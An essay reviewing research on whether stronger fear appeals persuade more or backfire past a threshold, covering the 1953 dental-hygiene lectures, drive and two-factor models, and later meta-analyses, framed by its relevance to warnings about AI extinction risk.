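# Does stronger fear persuade more, or backfire past a threshold? The dispute and what it means for AI extinction warnings

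## What the dispute is about

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger and recommends an action against it, such as a road-safety film or a picture of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet. Anyone who writes one has to decide how frightening to make it. For example, a university health service that wants its students to get a flu vaccination might have drafted two leaflets with the same advice but have the money to print only one. The first explains in a level tone that flu is unpleasant and sometimes dangerous, while the second tells the story of a student who ended up on a ventilator.

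Psychologists have disagreed about whether stronger fear persuades more since 1953, when Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach reported that a more frightening talk on dental hygiene persuaded schoolchildren less than a milder one. Some researchers expect persuasion to rise with fear up to a point and then fall, a pattern they call the inverted U. Others think it keeps rising, or rises and then levels off, or depends on whether people see a way out of the danger. Institutions disagree too. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance believes they don't work.

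People who warn that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans face the same choice between saying so bluntly and toning it down. If messages become less persuasive past some level of fear, the blunt warning may lose listeners whom a softer one would have won. If they don't, toning it down may needlessly lose support.

### The parts of a fear appeal

Shen and Dillard (2014), in *Threat, Fear, and Persuasion*, divide a fear appeal into a threat component and an action component, usually in that order. The threat component covers severity, meaning how bad the harm is, and susceptibility, meaning how likely it is to affect the person addressed. In the flu leaflet, severity is the fever, the missed exams and, in rare cases, a hospital stay. Susceptibility is the chance that this reader, who shares a kitchen with six other people, will catch the flu. The action component covers response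 efficacy, the belief that the vaccine works, and self-efficacy, the belief that one can get it. A line about free vaccinations on campus should strengthen self-efficacy.

The two leaflets resemble the messages used in a real experiment. Dillard and Anderson, whose 2004 data Shen and Dillard later re-analysed, gave people one of two messages about influenza. The high-threat version used more vivid language and a more personal narrative. Both versions had the same passage on vaccination, which explained its benefits and told students how to get it free from the campus health service. Because only the threat changed, a difference in what the two groups planned to do would suggest that the threat caused it.

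A writer can make a message more frightening by describing the threat as more severe or the reader as more susceptible to it, without changing the other. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) quotes the wording of an older experiment on breast cancer. Both susceptibility messages gave the figure of one woman in fourteen, but only the stronger one added "You also run that risk!" One severity message stressed that many women die of the disease, and the other that doctors can cure a number of the cases they catch early.

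*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) collects examples of messages that raise or lower readers' sense of efficacy regarding the recommended action. A tetanus message told readers that vaccination was the single best way to prevent the disease (response efficacy). A warning about cyber-attacks told them that they could easily protect themselves by logging out and choosing secure passwords (self-efficacy). In another experiment, some participants read that breast self-examination was difficult to carry out and less effective at finding cancer. Experimenters have generally treated such discouragement as equivalent to saying nothing about efficacy. The two probably differ, because a message that omits efficacy leaves readers with their existing beliefs about the remedy.

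### Depicted fear, felt fear and what counts as persuasion

The ventilator story is alarming, but some students will not be frightened by it. Depicted fear is how frightening the message is, and felt fear is how frightened its audience reports being. Tannenbaum and colleagues stress the distinction because researchers have so often ignored it. Only 71 of the 248 samples of participants they pooled came with any direct measure of fear. In the others, the experimenters changed the message and assumed that fear changed with it.

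It is risky to assume that a message designed to frighten people will do so. Shen and Dillard cite a study of public service announcements about HIV and AIDS in which only two thirds of the fear appeals produced fear, and 97% changed at least two emotions. More recently, *The Role of Fear, Hope, Message Fatigue, and Message Shocking Value* reported an experiment on monitoring waste water for COVID-19 that compared a message designed to frighten with plain information. Average reported fear was 1.73 after the frightening message and 1.36 after the plain one, a reliable but modest difference.

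O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, argues that the strength of a fear appeal should be defined by its content rather than by how much it frightens people. He compares strength to length, since a message with more words is longer whether or not readers notice. If strength meant the amount of fear aroused, he says, researchers could advise writers to frighten people a lot but couldn't tell them what sort of message would do so. He still considers felt fear worth measuring, as a possible link between the message and its effect.

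Readers who mix up the two kinds of fear can mistake a finding about emotion for evidence on persuasion. Li (2026), in *Affect-inducing cues in risk messages*, studied 228 discussion threads about a COVID-19 variant on the Chinese platform Zhihu and found an inverted U, in which the share of negative comments rose and then fell as the fear in the opening post increased. Li did not measure whether anyone changed their mind or took a precaution, so the curve shows how depicted fear relates to commenters' emotion but not whether it persuades them.

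Persuasion covers at least three outcomes. An attitude is what someone thinks of the recommended action, which researchers often measure on scales such as foolish to wise. An intention is a plan to take the action, and researchers typically ask people how strongly they agree that they will do so soon. Behaviour is what people then do, measured by their own reports or by medical records. A student can think flu vaccination is wise and intend to get vaccinated, but never do it.

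There tends to be less evidence further along that path. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally had favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, with larger effects on attitudes. Only one study measured behaviour, and it found no difference in tetanus vaccine uptake between people who saw a flipchart with a fear appeal and people who saw one without. Tannenbaum and colleagues average attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one score, and defend this by pointing out that the three agreed closely in studies that measured them all. This is somewhat reassuring, but only 17 of their 248 samples measured all three.

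### Reading the numbers

Experiments use different scales, so researchers convert their results into a common unit, the effect size d. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose readers of the frightening leaflet rate their intention to get vaccinated at 4.5 out of 7 on average, readers of the mild one rate theirs at 4.0, and the standard deviation is 2. Then d is 0.5 divided by 2, or 0.25. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

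A single experiment gives an estimate that chance has pushed up or down. A 95% confidence interval is a range around that estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true value 95 times in 100. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect. A meta-analysis pools the estimates from many studies into one, usually giving more precise studies more weight. I² is the percentage of the variation between those studies that reflects real differences rather than chance.

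Tannenbaum and colleagues found that groups that saw the more frightening message were, on average, somewhat more persuaded (d = 0.29, confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). Other meta-analyses that Bigsby and Albarracín list report average effects from 0.08 to 0.52. The I² was 85% in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis, which means that fear appeals differ in how well they work by more than chance would explain, and that the average may not fit any particular message. In the 71 samples with a fear measure, the stronger messages raised reported fear by a full standard deviation (d = 1.00) but persuasion by only 0.30.

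Some of the comparison groups behind the 0.29 average had read a milder warning, some a neutral text and some nothing at all, and where a study offered a choice the analysts preferred the group with no message. The average therefore mostly concerns whether a relatively frightening message works better than a less frightening one or none. The health service already knows that it will print something, so the 0.29 is not a good reason for it to print the ventilator story.

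### Three shapes, and why two doses are too few

The health service needs to know the shape of the relation between fear and persuasion. A message version's dose is the level of fear it depicts relative to the other versions in the same study. The table shows invented persuasion scores, out of 100, for four doses under each of three shapes. People who see no message score 10 on average.

| Dose | Linear relation | Plateau | Inverted U |
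|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Moderate | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Strong | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Extreme | 50 | 40 | 30 |

If the relation is linear, each step up in fear adds the same amount of persuasion. If it plateaus, the last step adds nothing, and if it is an inverted U, the last step reduces persuasion.

A study must measure at least three levels of fear to show a bend. If it compares only mild with moderate, it finds a gain of 10 whichever column is true. If it compares only mild with extreme, it finds a gain of 30, 20 or 10, depending on the column. Since nobody knows the true scores in advance, any of these results would look like evidence that more fear persuades more. Comparing strong with extreme would show the fall in the last column, but two points fit a straight line sloping down as well as they fit a curve. Studies that follow fear as it rises and falls within one person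 also need at least three points.

Pooling many two-dose studies doesn't solve this problem, because one study's moderate message may be another study's mild one. So Tannenbaum and colleagues tested the shape of the relationship using only the 21 samples, out of 248, in which the same experiment had at least three levels of depicted fear.

Three doses can also fall short, if all of them sit on the rising part of the curve. A study that stopped at "strong" in the table would see a straight line in every column. Shu Scott Li and James Price Dillard, in an article for SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describe an experiment by Hye Jin Yoon and Spencer Tinkham with a sunscreen advertisement in low-, medium- and high-fear versions. The high-fear version came out as the most persuasive. But average reported fear never passed the midpoint of the scale in any version, so on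 the usual reading nobody was frightened enough for a downward slope to appear. (Li and Dillard go on to dispute that the midpoint is the right standard for judging fear.)

The sunscreen result is also less certain than that summary makes it sound. When Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the high dose with the medium dose in four subgroups from Yoon and Tinkham's paper, the high dose did better in two and worse in two, with d ranging from −0.48 to 0.30. Each subgroup had only 24 readers per version, so the 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.57 either side of the estimates, and all four include zero. A study with three doses can therefore leave the shape of the relationship between fear and persuasion as uncertain as a study with two, if few people receive each dose.

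### Downturn and backfire

In the inverted-U column, the extreme message scores 30 and the strong one 40. This is a downturn, meaning that a stronger message persuades less than a milder one. The extreme message still scores 20 points more than no message. It would backfire only if it scored below 10, leaving readers further from the recommendation than if they had received no message. A health service that learned of a downturn should print a milder leaflet. If it learned that its frightening leaflet backfires, and it had no other, it should send the students nothing.

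Researchers often treat a downturn and a backfire as the same thing. Tannenbaum and colleagues call any negative effect size a backfire, even when the comparison group read a milder fear appeal, and they describe the fall that the inverted U predicts between moderate and high fear the same way. *Desire versus Efficacy in Smokers’ Paradoxical Reactions to Pictorial Health Warnings* lists the 1953 dental study under "boomerang effects", another name for backfire, because compliance fell as the message grew more frightening, though a fall from one dose to the next is by itself only a downturn.

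To show a downturn, an experimenter has to compare a stronger version of the message with a milder one. Showing backfire requires a group that received no message, and preferably also a measurement of everyone beforehand. *Desire versus Efficacy* offers a better candidate for backfire than the dental study does, because smokers with little confidence that they could quit became less intent on quitting after they saw pictorial warnings. A comparison group that saw no warnings would help to show whether their intention would have weakened anyway.

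Apparent backfire can also come from poor measurement. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated an earlier experiment in which corrections of vaccine myths had seemed to strengthen belief in them. It added questions before the correction and replaced single questions with sets of several, because answers to a single question are often unreliable and earlier work had linked single questions to findings of backfire. The effect did not reappear. The study tested corrections, not fear, but the same measurement problem applies to research on fear. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, a replication study of climate messages, also raises the possibility that participants guess what the experimenter is after and answer accordingly. So a small drop on one question, in a study without an unexposed group, is weak evidence that a warning backfired.

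## The case that extreme fear backfires

A smoker frightened by a film about lung cancer could quit, but he could also switch the film off, decide that doctors exaggerate, or remind himself that his grandfather smoked until he was ninety. Any of these would reduce his fear, and quitting is by far the hardest. Psychologists who think very frightening warnings fail start from this observation. They accept that a warning has to worry people a bit, because someone who isn't worried has no reason to act. But they think that past some level of fear, people care more about feeling less afraid than about being safer.

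Irving Janis, the psychologist most closely associated with this view, called the result defensive avoidance. *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages* (Boster and Mongeau, 1984) quotes his description of an audience that becomes motivated to "ignore, minimize, or deny the importance of the threat". *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals*, by the marketing scholar Stuteville (1970), describes how smokers do this. Some dispute the evidence. The Tobacco Institute ordered 600,000 reprints of a 1968 magazine article that treated the danger of smoking as an open question, and mailed them to doctors, teachers and lawyers. Other smokers accept the evidence but believe they will be the exception, or joke about the danger. Stuteville admits that these ideas are extremely hard to prove or disprove.

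Stuteville does offer some evidence from outside the laboratory. In the early 1960s two women died after eating a can of spoiled tuna, and Americans almost stopped buying tuna, although the danger was tiny next to that of smoking. After the Surgeon General's report on smoking in 1964, cigarette shipments fell by 2.4% that year and rose by 2.8% the next. He argues that tuna eaters could easily eat something else, while smokers had a habit to defend. That seems plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence about how frightening a warning should be, since cigarettes and tuna differ in so many other ways. It mostly suggests that frightening people works better when the safe option is easy for them to choose.

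### The dental hygiene lectures

The dispute began with an experiment reported in *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications* (Janis and Feshbach, 1953). Janis and Feshbach wrote three versions of a 15-minute illustrated lecture on dental hygiene, with the same information about tooth decay and the same advice. The strong version emphasised pain, disease and damage to the body. The moderate version described the same dangers more factually, and the minimal version rarely mentioned them. The same speaker recorded all three.

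The researchers divided 200 Connecticut high-school students into four groups. Three each heard one of the lectures, and a control group heard a talk about the human eye. All the students filled in a health questionnaire a week before the talk, with the dental questions mixed in among others, and again a week after it. The table shows the share of each group that moved towards the recommended dental practices, minus the share that moved away.

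| Lecture | Net change towards the advice |
|---|---|
| Minimal fear | 36% |
| Moderate fear | 22% |
| Strong fear | 8% |
| Control (the human eye) | 0% |

The mildest lecture did best, and each step up in fear made the lecture less effective. The results form an inverted U only if the control group is counted as a dose of zero, which gives 0, 36, 22 and 8. But the control group heard no dental advice, so the rise from 0 to 36 may have come from the advice rather than the fear. Boster and Mongeau left the control group out of their analysis because its talk was on a different subject.

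The experiment doesn't show backfire either, since the students who heard the strong lecture followed the advice at least as much as the control group did. With about fifty students in each group, even the downturn is somewhat uncertain. Chance could easily produce a 14-point gap between lectures at adjacent levels of fear, but it is less likely to explain the 28-point gap between the minimal and strong lectures.

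Students learned the facts equally well from all three versions. Those who heard the strong lecture rated it more interesting and higher in quality, but they also disliked it most and complained most about its content. A week later, Janis and Feshbach gave the students a message that contradicted the lecture. The minimal-fear group resisted it best, while according to Stuteville it easily won over the students who had heard the strong lecture. This is arguably more worrying for campaigners than the first result, because people who hear a public warning usually hear someone dispute it too.

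The strong lecture may have done badly because students found it hard to believe, rather than because it frightened them. Stuteville, who is on Janis's side, argues that high-school students know neglected teeth rarely lead to the consequences the lecture depicted. A lecture on a more believable danger could have been just as frightening without students rejecting it.

### How unrelieved fear could teach avoidance

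Also in 1953, in a book with Carl Hovland and Harold Kelley, Janis proposed a theory of why this might happen. Researchers call it the drive model because it treats fear as a drive, like thirst. As Shen and Dillard describe it, fear is unpleasant, so people look for something that will reduce it. Whatever reduces the fear feels rewarding, and people learn to do it again. If thinking about the recommended action brings relief, they adopt the recommendation. If it doesn't, they try something else, such as denying the danger or avoiding the message, and if that brings relief they learn to do that instead.

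The theory explains why a stronger message might do worse even though its advice is the same. Suppose hearing how to brush properly can remove five units of fear. A lecture that creates four units leaves students calm and in favour of brushing. A lecture that creates nine leaves them with four, which they can most easily remove by no longer thinking about teeth. Janis and Feshbach suggested that this had happened to the students who heard the strong lecture. It would also explain why the opposing message persuaded them, because people who are still tense feel relief when they are told the danger isn't real.

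Their data are consistent with this explanation but don't demonstrate it. The questionnaires didn't track changes in each student's fear during the lecture, so nobody knows whether the strong lecture left its audience more tense or whether leftover tension led them to reject the advice. Researchers have since tracked fear within individuals, and *Threat appeals and persuasion*, a study on flossing, concludes from such data that the drive model deserves another look.

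### Why the best dose might differ

In 1967 Janis extended the theory to allow for different people and topics. The following year, he and Howard Leventhal described three states. People who are barely afraid dismiss the danger with a general reassurance. People who are moderately afraid become alert and look for ways to be safe, which makes them receptive to sensible advice. People who are very afraid can't stop thinking about the danger, and they end up denying it or detaching themselves from it. In this theory, persuasion rises with fear and then falls, forming an inverted U whose height, width and peak depend on the content of the message, the situation and the person. Researchers call this the family of curves.

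For example, a trusted speaker may frighten people more than one they doubt, because they believe the description of the danger. They may also believe the advice, and so find it more reassuring. Persuasion could then peak at a higher level of fear for the trusted speaker.

Janis and Feshbach had already found signs of such differences in a 1954 follow-up paper, which separated chronically anxious students from the rest. The strong lecture's disadvantage showed up mainly among the anxious students. This fits the theory well, since anxious people presumably start closer to their limit, but the analysis divided groups of fifty into smaller ones, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

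Later work found a similar pattern. In *Fear Appeal in Traffic Safety Advertising*, Janssens and De Pelsmacker (2007) showed anti-speeding advertisements to 197 people. The highly frightening ones produced a more positive attitude among people low in anxiety, though only in a particular media context. Stuteville also cites a 1964 dissertation in which fear appeals changed the attitudes of smokers, except those who felt vulnerable to the diseases in question. If this pattern is real, strong warnings would fail to persuade the people most at risk.

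The family of curves can fit almost any result. A researcher can say that both messages were on the rising side of the curve if the stronger one persuades more, or on the falling side if it persuades less. The dental result fits only if the peak for that topic and those students lay below the level of the moderate lecture, and nobody said so beforehand. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to say where the peak lies for a given audience before they run the experiment.

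### McGuire's two factors

William McGuire, another psychologist, derived the inverted U without assuming that people learn to avoid frightening messages. In his account, people must take in a message (reception) and then accept it (yielding) to be persuaded. Fear makes them more willing to yield because they want to escape the danger. But it also distracts them and sets off habits such as turning away, so they take in less. The chance of persuasion is the chance of reception multiplied by the chance of yielding.

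Let F be the level of fear, from 0 to 1. The simplest version of McGuire's model sets the chance of reception at 1 − F and the chance of yielding at F, so persuasion is F(1 − F). When F is 0.2, 80% of people take the message in and 20% of those yield, so the message persuades 16% of the audience. When F is 0.5, it persuades 25%. When F is 0.8, it persuades only 16% again, because most of those who would have yielded never took the message in. The curve peaks at F = 0.5, where its slope, 1 − 2F, is zero. McGuire used exponential curves for reception and yielding instead of straight lines, but they give the same general shape.

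The formula also explains why people could react differently to the same message. Suppose a calm student starts at a fear level of 0 and an anxious one starts at 0.3. A message that adds 0.5 takes the calm student to the peak, where the chance of persuasion is 25%, and the anxious one to 0.8, where it is 16%. A milder message that adds 0.2 gives the calm student a 16% chance and the anxious one a 25% chance. This matches McGuire's earlier prediction, reported by Stuteville, that fear helps persuasion when people have little initial concern and hinders it when they are already concerned.

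But the downturn depends on how much fear interferes with reception, and it might interfere less with a short, simple message. If reception falls only half as fast, to 1 − F/2, then persuasion is F(1 − F/2), which keeps rising until F = 1, where it reaches 50%. So someone could accept McGuire's account and still conclude that a simple warning should be as frightening as possible. The formula also never gives a value below zero, so it can produce a downturn but not a backfire. At worst, nobody takes the message in and everyone stays as they were.

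The dental experiment does not fit the reception half of McGuire's account well. Students who heard the strong lecture learned its facts as well as everyone else, so the problem arose after they had taken in the message. McGuire could reply that fear also prompts resistance in people who have understood a message, and Boster and Mongeau describe his theory in those broader terms. But his explanation would then look much like Janis's.

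Kenneth Higbee suggested in 1970 that the curve might instead arise because, as a message depicts worse consequences, people see them as more serious but also less likely. If people act on seriousness and likelihood combined, a moderately bad outcome that they expect could move them more than a terrible one that seems unlikely. Stuteville made a similar point about the students who knew that bad teeth rarely end in disaster.

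### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

In 1970 Leventhal moved away from the drive model and argued that a frightening message sets off two processes at once. In danger control, people treat the threat as a problem and look for information about how to deal with it, which leads them towards the message's recommendation. In fear control, they try to calm their own feelings, for instance by avoiding the subject, which often leads them away from the recommendation. A driver who has just seen a film of a crash may check his tyres, change the channel, or do both.

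Leventhal's own words suggest he thought stronger fear would usually persuade more. Boster and Mongeau quote him as expecting that "for the most part there will be positive associations between fear and persuasion", which fits his view that fear can accompany danger control without disrupting it. Shen and Dillard instead read him as expecting the most frightened people to be the most likely to reject a message. Brian Sternthal and Samuel Craig later turned the theory into an inverted U by adding that strong fear eventually disrupts danger control. In their version, low fear prompts little effort either to control the danger or to calm down, moderate fear mostly prompts danger control, and at high fear the effort to calm down gets in the way.

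Ronald Rogers objected in 1975 that Leventhal didn't specify which features of a message trigger each process. Boster and Mongeau go further and call the theory unfalsifiable, because it allows for every possible outcome of an experiment without predicting when each will occur. This seems right about the theory as Leventhal left it. The distinction between the two processes is still useful, because it lets researchers measure whether people are thinking about the danger or about their own distress, as well as how frightened they are.

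### What later experiments found

Janis and Terwilliger (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Psychological Resistances to Fear Arousing Communications*, tried to observe defensive avoidance more directly. They interviewed 31 adult smokers about their habits, then gave each a high-threat or low-threat message about smoking. They concluded that strong fear motivates people to resist a message's arguments. The study is reasonable evidence that some people argue back when a message scares them. With only about fifteen smokers per version, it is weak evidence about how many of them a milder message would have persuaded. Because all the participants smoked, it is also weak evidence about people without a habit to protect.

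In 1970 Stuteville claimed that several researchers had replicated the dental result. He mentioned one exception, an attempt with Air Force recruits in which the experimenters couldn't produce different levels of fear about dental hygiene. That attempt isn't evidence for or against the theory, because the recruits were all about equally frightened.

In other experiments, stronger fear messages persuaded more. Leventhal and his colleagues got more Yale students to take free tetanus shots with a strong message than with a moderate one, and Chester Insko and his colleagues found that strong messages were better at convincing seventh graders never to smoke. Murray Hewgill and Gerald Miller reported in 1965 that a more frightening message changed attitudes more when the speaker was credible. According to *Fear Appeals*, a summary of the study, Hewgill and Miller had predicted this result and presented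 it as one of few such findings at the time.

Stuteville argued that the contrary studies had tested easier cases. A tetanus shot takes one visit, and a child who doesn't smoke has no habit to give up. This is a fair point about those two experiments, but brushing one's teeth properly isn't much of a sacrifice either, and the strong-fear lecture still did badly in 1953.

The largest of these early tests, Chu's *Fear Arousal, Efficacy, and Imminency* (1966), found some support for each side. Chu had 1,204 schoolchildren hear talks about the danger of roundworms and counted how many then wanted to take a drug against them. More children wanted the drug when the talk described the harm as greater or more likely, the reverse of the dental result. But the mild talks held up better against a later message that contradicted them, as in 1953. Children also tended to play down the threat when the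 talk offered a less effective remedy, which is consistent with defensive avoidance. The claim that strong warnings are easier to undo may therefore be better supported than the claim that they persuade fewer people initially.

It is also unclear whether the original finding concerned behaviour, because Janis and Feshbach relied on students' questionnaire answers. *Effects of feedback and persuasive communications on dental hygiene behavior*, a 1973 thesis, used a chemical test to measure how well schoolchildren brushed before they saw an optimistic or a frightening film and up to ten weeks afterwards. Contrary to the author's prediction, the optimistic film did not improve brushing more than the control conditions did. The results suggested that the repeated testing itself had led children to brush better.

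The pooled evidence hasn't supported Janis either. When Tannenbaum and colleagues compared high with moderate levels of fear across experiments, they didn't find the drop in persuasion he predicted. His defenders can reply that few experimenters frighten anyone very much. Across 40 studies, Boster and Mongeau found an average correlation of only 0.36 between the version of a message people received and the fear they reported, so many supposedly strong messages may never have been frightening enough to backfire. Ethics committees make this limitation hard to fix. But this reply doesn't work for the 1953 experiment, because it would be strange if a talk about tooth decay had frightened students past their limit while warnings about tetanus and cancer had not.

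## The case that more fear persuades more

Janis's opponents could accept that some frightened people look away, as long as they showed that extra fear persuades more people than it drives away. Howard Leventhal, who later distinguished danger control from fear control, ran several of the experiments that tested this.

### Tetanus shots and chest X-rays

In the mid-1960s, the Yale health centre was offering free tetanus vaccinations, and Leventhal wanted to know what would get senior students to take them. According to Anecdote, a storytelling website, he made two booklets with the same information about the vaccination, one describing the disease dispassionately and the other dramatically. In *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965) also varied the advice, giving some students a general recommendation to get vaccinated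 and others a specific plan for doing it. They then recorded who went for a shot.

Fear made students view vaccination more favourably and express stronger intentions to get it. But most of the students who got vaccinated had the specific plan, and the level of fear made no difference to how many did. Some fear did seem necessary, because students didn't act without any. Stuteville wrote that the strong message got more students vaccinated, but Leventhal and his colleagues did not report that. Boster and Mongeau list the experiment among those with a negative correlation between fear and behaviour, though the correlation was presumably small.

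The results for attitudes are more favourable to strong fear. Among students who had never had a tetanus shot, the frightening booklet improved attitudes a little when it came with general advice and more when it came with a plan. Among those who had already had one, it helped only without a plan. It did not make attitudes worse in either group. A 1966 follow-up found a somewhat different pattern, in which fear helped when the advice was specific, whether or not students had had a shot before. So it's unclear how fear and instructions combine.

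*Sources of resistance to fear-arousing communications on smoking and lung cancer* (Leventhal and Watts, 1966) describes a similar experiment on smoking by Leventhal and Patricia Niles. Three messages gave the same advice to stop smoking and have a chest X-ray, and two of them added colour films about lung cancer. The researchers asked people whether they intended to follow the advice and checked whether they had the X-ray. Boster and Mongeau list Leventhal and Watts's own study as one in which stronger fear went with less of the recommended behaviour.

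This doesn't fit the idea that more fear always persuades more. One possible reason is that a student who gets a tetanus shot can stop worrying about tetanus, but a smoker who has an X-ray may find out that he has cancer. Avoiding the clinic might therefore be the quickest way for the smoker to feel better, as Janis would have predicted.

### Adding up the experiments

Individual experiments disagreed, so researchers began to pool them. Sutton's *Fear-arousing communications* (1982) was among the first reviews to do so, and Shen and Dillard list it with those that found a positive linear association between fear and persuasion. Sutton also outlined, without endorsing it, the simplest theory that would predict this association. It keeps the drive model but drops Janis's worry that people will calm down in some way other than changing their minds.

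A decade later, Sutton (1992) argued in *Shock Tactics and the Myth of the Inverted U* that studies using videotapes about smoking and seat belts contradict the inverted U. People who found the tapes more frightening had stronger intentions to follow the advice, and people with stronger intentions were more likely to report later that they had followed it. This evidence is less conclusive than an experiment that varies how frightening the message is, because researchers can't randomly assign how much fear people feel. For example, a smoker's existing wish to quit could explain both his fear and his later behaviour.

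Boster and Mongeau's 1984 analysis is more useful here because it compares the version of the message people received with the outcomes that followed. It reports correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. A positive correlation in the table means stronger versions produced more of the outcome. The last column gives the size of any bend in the relation, on the same scale.

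| Outcome | Studies | People | Average correlation | Range across studies | Average bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt fear | 40 | 7,016 | 0.36 | 0.17 to 0.81 | 0.07 (12 studies) |
| Attitude | 25 | 3,892 | 0.21 | −0.25 to 0.63 | 0.09 (14 studies) |
| Behaviour | 15 | 3,080 | 0.10 | −0.36 to 0.69 | 0.03 (8 studies) |

If each study had compared two groups of equal size, the 0.21 for attitudes would correspond to a d of about 0.43, and the 0.10 for behaviour to about 0.20. Boster and Mongeau had no separate category for intentions. They included only published studies because they believed most unpublished reports eventually reach a journal. This seems optimistic, since journals have often preferred experiments that find an effect, so the true averages may be somewhat lower.

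The correlations shrink from top to bottom. Boster and Mongeau explain this as a chain in which the message frightens people, their fear changes their attitude, and their attitude changes what they do. If fear is the only route from message to attitude, the correlation between message and attitude should equal the correlation between message and fear multiplied by the correlation between fear and attitude. In the 17 studies that measured both outcomes, the implied correlation between fear and attitude averaged 0.57. Multiplying that by 0.36, the correlation between message and fear, gives about 0.21, which matches the correlation between message and attitude.

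In individual studies, however, the implied correlation ranged from −0.61 to 1.57. A correlation can't exceed 1, so in some experiments either the measurements were poor or the message changed attitudes through something other than fear. For example, a stronger message might also contain a more convincing argument.

The chain implies that two versions of a message that barely differ in how much they frighten people can't differ much in how much they persuade them. Stronger contrasts between versions might therefore have produced larger effects, which is encouraging for people who favour strong warnings. Boster and Mongeau found some support for this, since studies in which the dose had a larger effect on felt fear also tended to find a larger effect on attitudes (a correlation of 0.41).

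### Looking for a bend

A positive average correlation doesn't rule out an inverted U, because persuasion could rise steeply and then fall a little, so researchers measure whether the relation bends. In the earlier table of invented scores, the moderate, strong and extreme doses score 30, 40 and 50 if the relation is linear, and the strong dose's score equals the average of the other two. If the relation is an inverted U, the scores are 30, 40 and 30, and the strong dose's score is 10 above that average. If it plateaus, they are 30, 40 and 40, and the strong dose's score is 5 above.

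The same idea can be written as an equation, persuasion = a + bF + cF², where F is fear. The graph is a straight line if c is zero and bends downwards if c is negative, as in McGuire's F(1 − F), which equals F − F² and so has a c of −1. The quadratic term is cF², and the test measures how much of the variation in persuasion it explains beyond what a straight line explains.

Boster and Mongeau put this quadratic effect at a correlation of 0.09 for attitudes. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so the linear effect explained about 4.4% of the variation in attitudes and the quadratic effect about 0.8%. For behaviour, the linear effect explained 1% and the quadratic effect 0.1%. They concluded that fear's relations with attitudes and behaviour were both linear.

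They called the 0.09 indistinguishable from zero because a single study of average size, about 147 people, could produce it by chance. That is a lenient standard for 14 studies with 2,056 people in total. But their measure for attitudes captures the size of a bend and not its direction, so chance bends in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. Even if every true relation were a straight line, studies of this size would show an average bend of up to about 0.07. The evidence is therefore consistent with at most a slight curve, which need not be a hump.

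Boster and Mongeau found one experiment that showed the predicted inverted U, by Krisher, Darley and Darley (1973). It measured behaviour in only 60 people. Another experiment, by Powell, showed a curve of a different shape.

In the next large review, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), Witte and Allen concluded that strong fear appeals convince people that a threat is serious and likely to affect them, and persuade more than weak ones. They also found that fear appeals provoke defensive avoidance, especially when people doubt the remedy. So Janis was right that frightened people avoid messages, but on average this avoidance didn't cancel out the gains from fear. Shen and Dillard report that none of these meta-analyses found evidence of a curve.

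They add that the studies they draw on compared different people, so they can't show how persuasion changes as one person's fear rises and falls. *Threat Appeals* (2017), a study of colonoscopy messages, later found a straight-line relationship between fear and persuasion when comparing different people, but an inverted U when tracking changes in each person's fear.

### Who the average describes

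Boster and Mongeau didn't conclude that more fear always persuades more. They thought the simple drive theory was wrong because several experiments had found negative correlations between fear and persuasion, and they looked for reasons why the results differed.

The largest difference they found was between volunteers and non-volunteers. The average correlation between dose and attitude was 0.32 in the 12 studies that clearly used volunteers, but 0.07 in the eight that clearly didn't. The difference could reflect something else about the studies, but Irwin Horowitz had tested it more directly in three experiments on drug abuse. In one, he and Gumenik invited people to sign up for a study, cancelled it, and later required everyone they had invited to take part in another. The more frightening message changed attitudes more among those who had signed up (a correlation of 0.33) but not among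 the others (−0.02). Over the three experiments, the average correlations were 0.42 for volunteers and −0.01 for non-volunteers.

If fear changes volunteers' attitudes more than other people's, laboratory results could overstate how much a frightening campaign will persuade the public, since people don't volunteer to see a poster at a bus stop. But when Boster and Mongeau looked at behaviour instead of attitudes, fear had a stronger effect on people who hadn't volunteered. Few studies measured behaviour, so that reversal may be chance, but it is still a reason not to put much weight on the difference between volunteers and everyone else.

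They found the same inconsistency with age. Stronger messages changed the attitudes of older participants more, but changed the behaviour of younger ones more.

The effect of stronger messages varied slightly, but more regularly, with anxiety. In a 1959 experiment, Goldstein gave high-school students a mild or a strong message about dental hygiene. The strength of the message made no difference among students who tended to cope with threats (−0.01), but the stronger message did worse among those who tended to avoid them (−0.25). Wheatley and Oshikawa found a similar but weaker split with messages about life insurance, where the stronger message did better among calm people (0.15) and worse among anxious ones (−0.07). In both experiments the difference between the groups could have been due to chance, although it runs in the direction Janis and Feshbach reported in 1954. Janis may therefore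 have been right that stronger fear persuades less, but only among anxious people.

The speaker's credibility seems to matter less to the effect of fear than researchers once thought. Hewgill and Miller presented their 1965 experiment as evidence that fear works better coming from a credible source, but Boster and Mongeau calculated that credibility had almost no influence on the effect of fear in that experiment (a correlation of 0.04). Two later experiments seemed to show an influence, but it largely disappeared when Boster and Mongeau set aside one group that received no message and another that wasn't told who the speaker was. This weakens Janis's suggestion that persuasion peaks at a higher level of fear when people trust the speaker, though it's hard to locate a peak from three experiments that each compared only two levels of fear.

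### Were the messages too mild?

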